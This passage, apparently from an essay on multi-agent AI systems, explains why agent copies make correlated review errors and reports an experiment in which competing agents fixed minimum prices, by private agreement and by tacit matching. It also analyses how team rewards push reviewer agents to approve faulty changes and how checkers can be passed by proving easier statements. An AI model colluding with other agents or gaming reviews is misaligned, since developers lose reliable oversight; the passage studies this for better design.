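Agents that share a model and a plan are also worse at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of faults. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss a fault 0.8% of the time, but three that make identical mistakes would still miss 20%. Real copies fall between the two. When Anthropic asked agents in a swarm for impressive individual projects, over half chose to build ray tracers, which simulate light to draw images, or compilers that can compile themselves. Agents with similar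 projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another. Using different models or different evidence would make reviewers more independent, though perhaps harder to coordinate.

The same things that help agents work together can help them work against a developer. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale prices, each for its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices through a public list. These agents found a common interest even though they were competing. Agents on the same team have one from the start, which can be a problem if the developer relies on some of them to check the others.

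If the team objective counts merged changes, a reviewer adds 1 to the count by approving a faulty change and gains nothing by rejecting it. A team reward therefore favors approval. A difference reward does too, because any action that raises it also raises the team objective. The developer can change the objective to count only changes that later prove sound, or reward the reviewer for confirmed faults instead of the team's score. The second option deliberately gives the reviewer and the coders different objectives. It also needs an outside test of what counts as a fault, or the reviewer may learn to reject good work.

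An automatic checker has no stake in the result, but it can only check what its designers specify. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. In the Fermat run, the developers supplied the 60 statements and their definitions in advance, which gave the agents less opportunity to pass the check by proving something easier.
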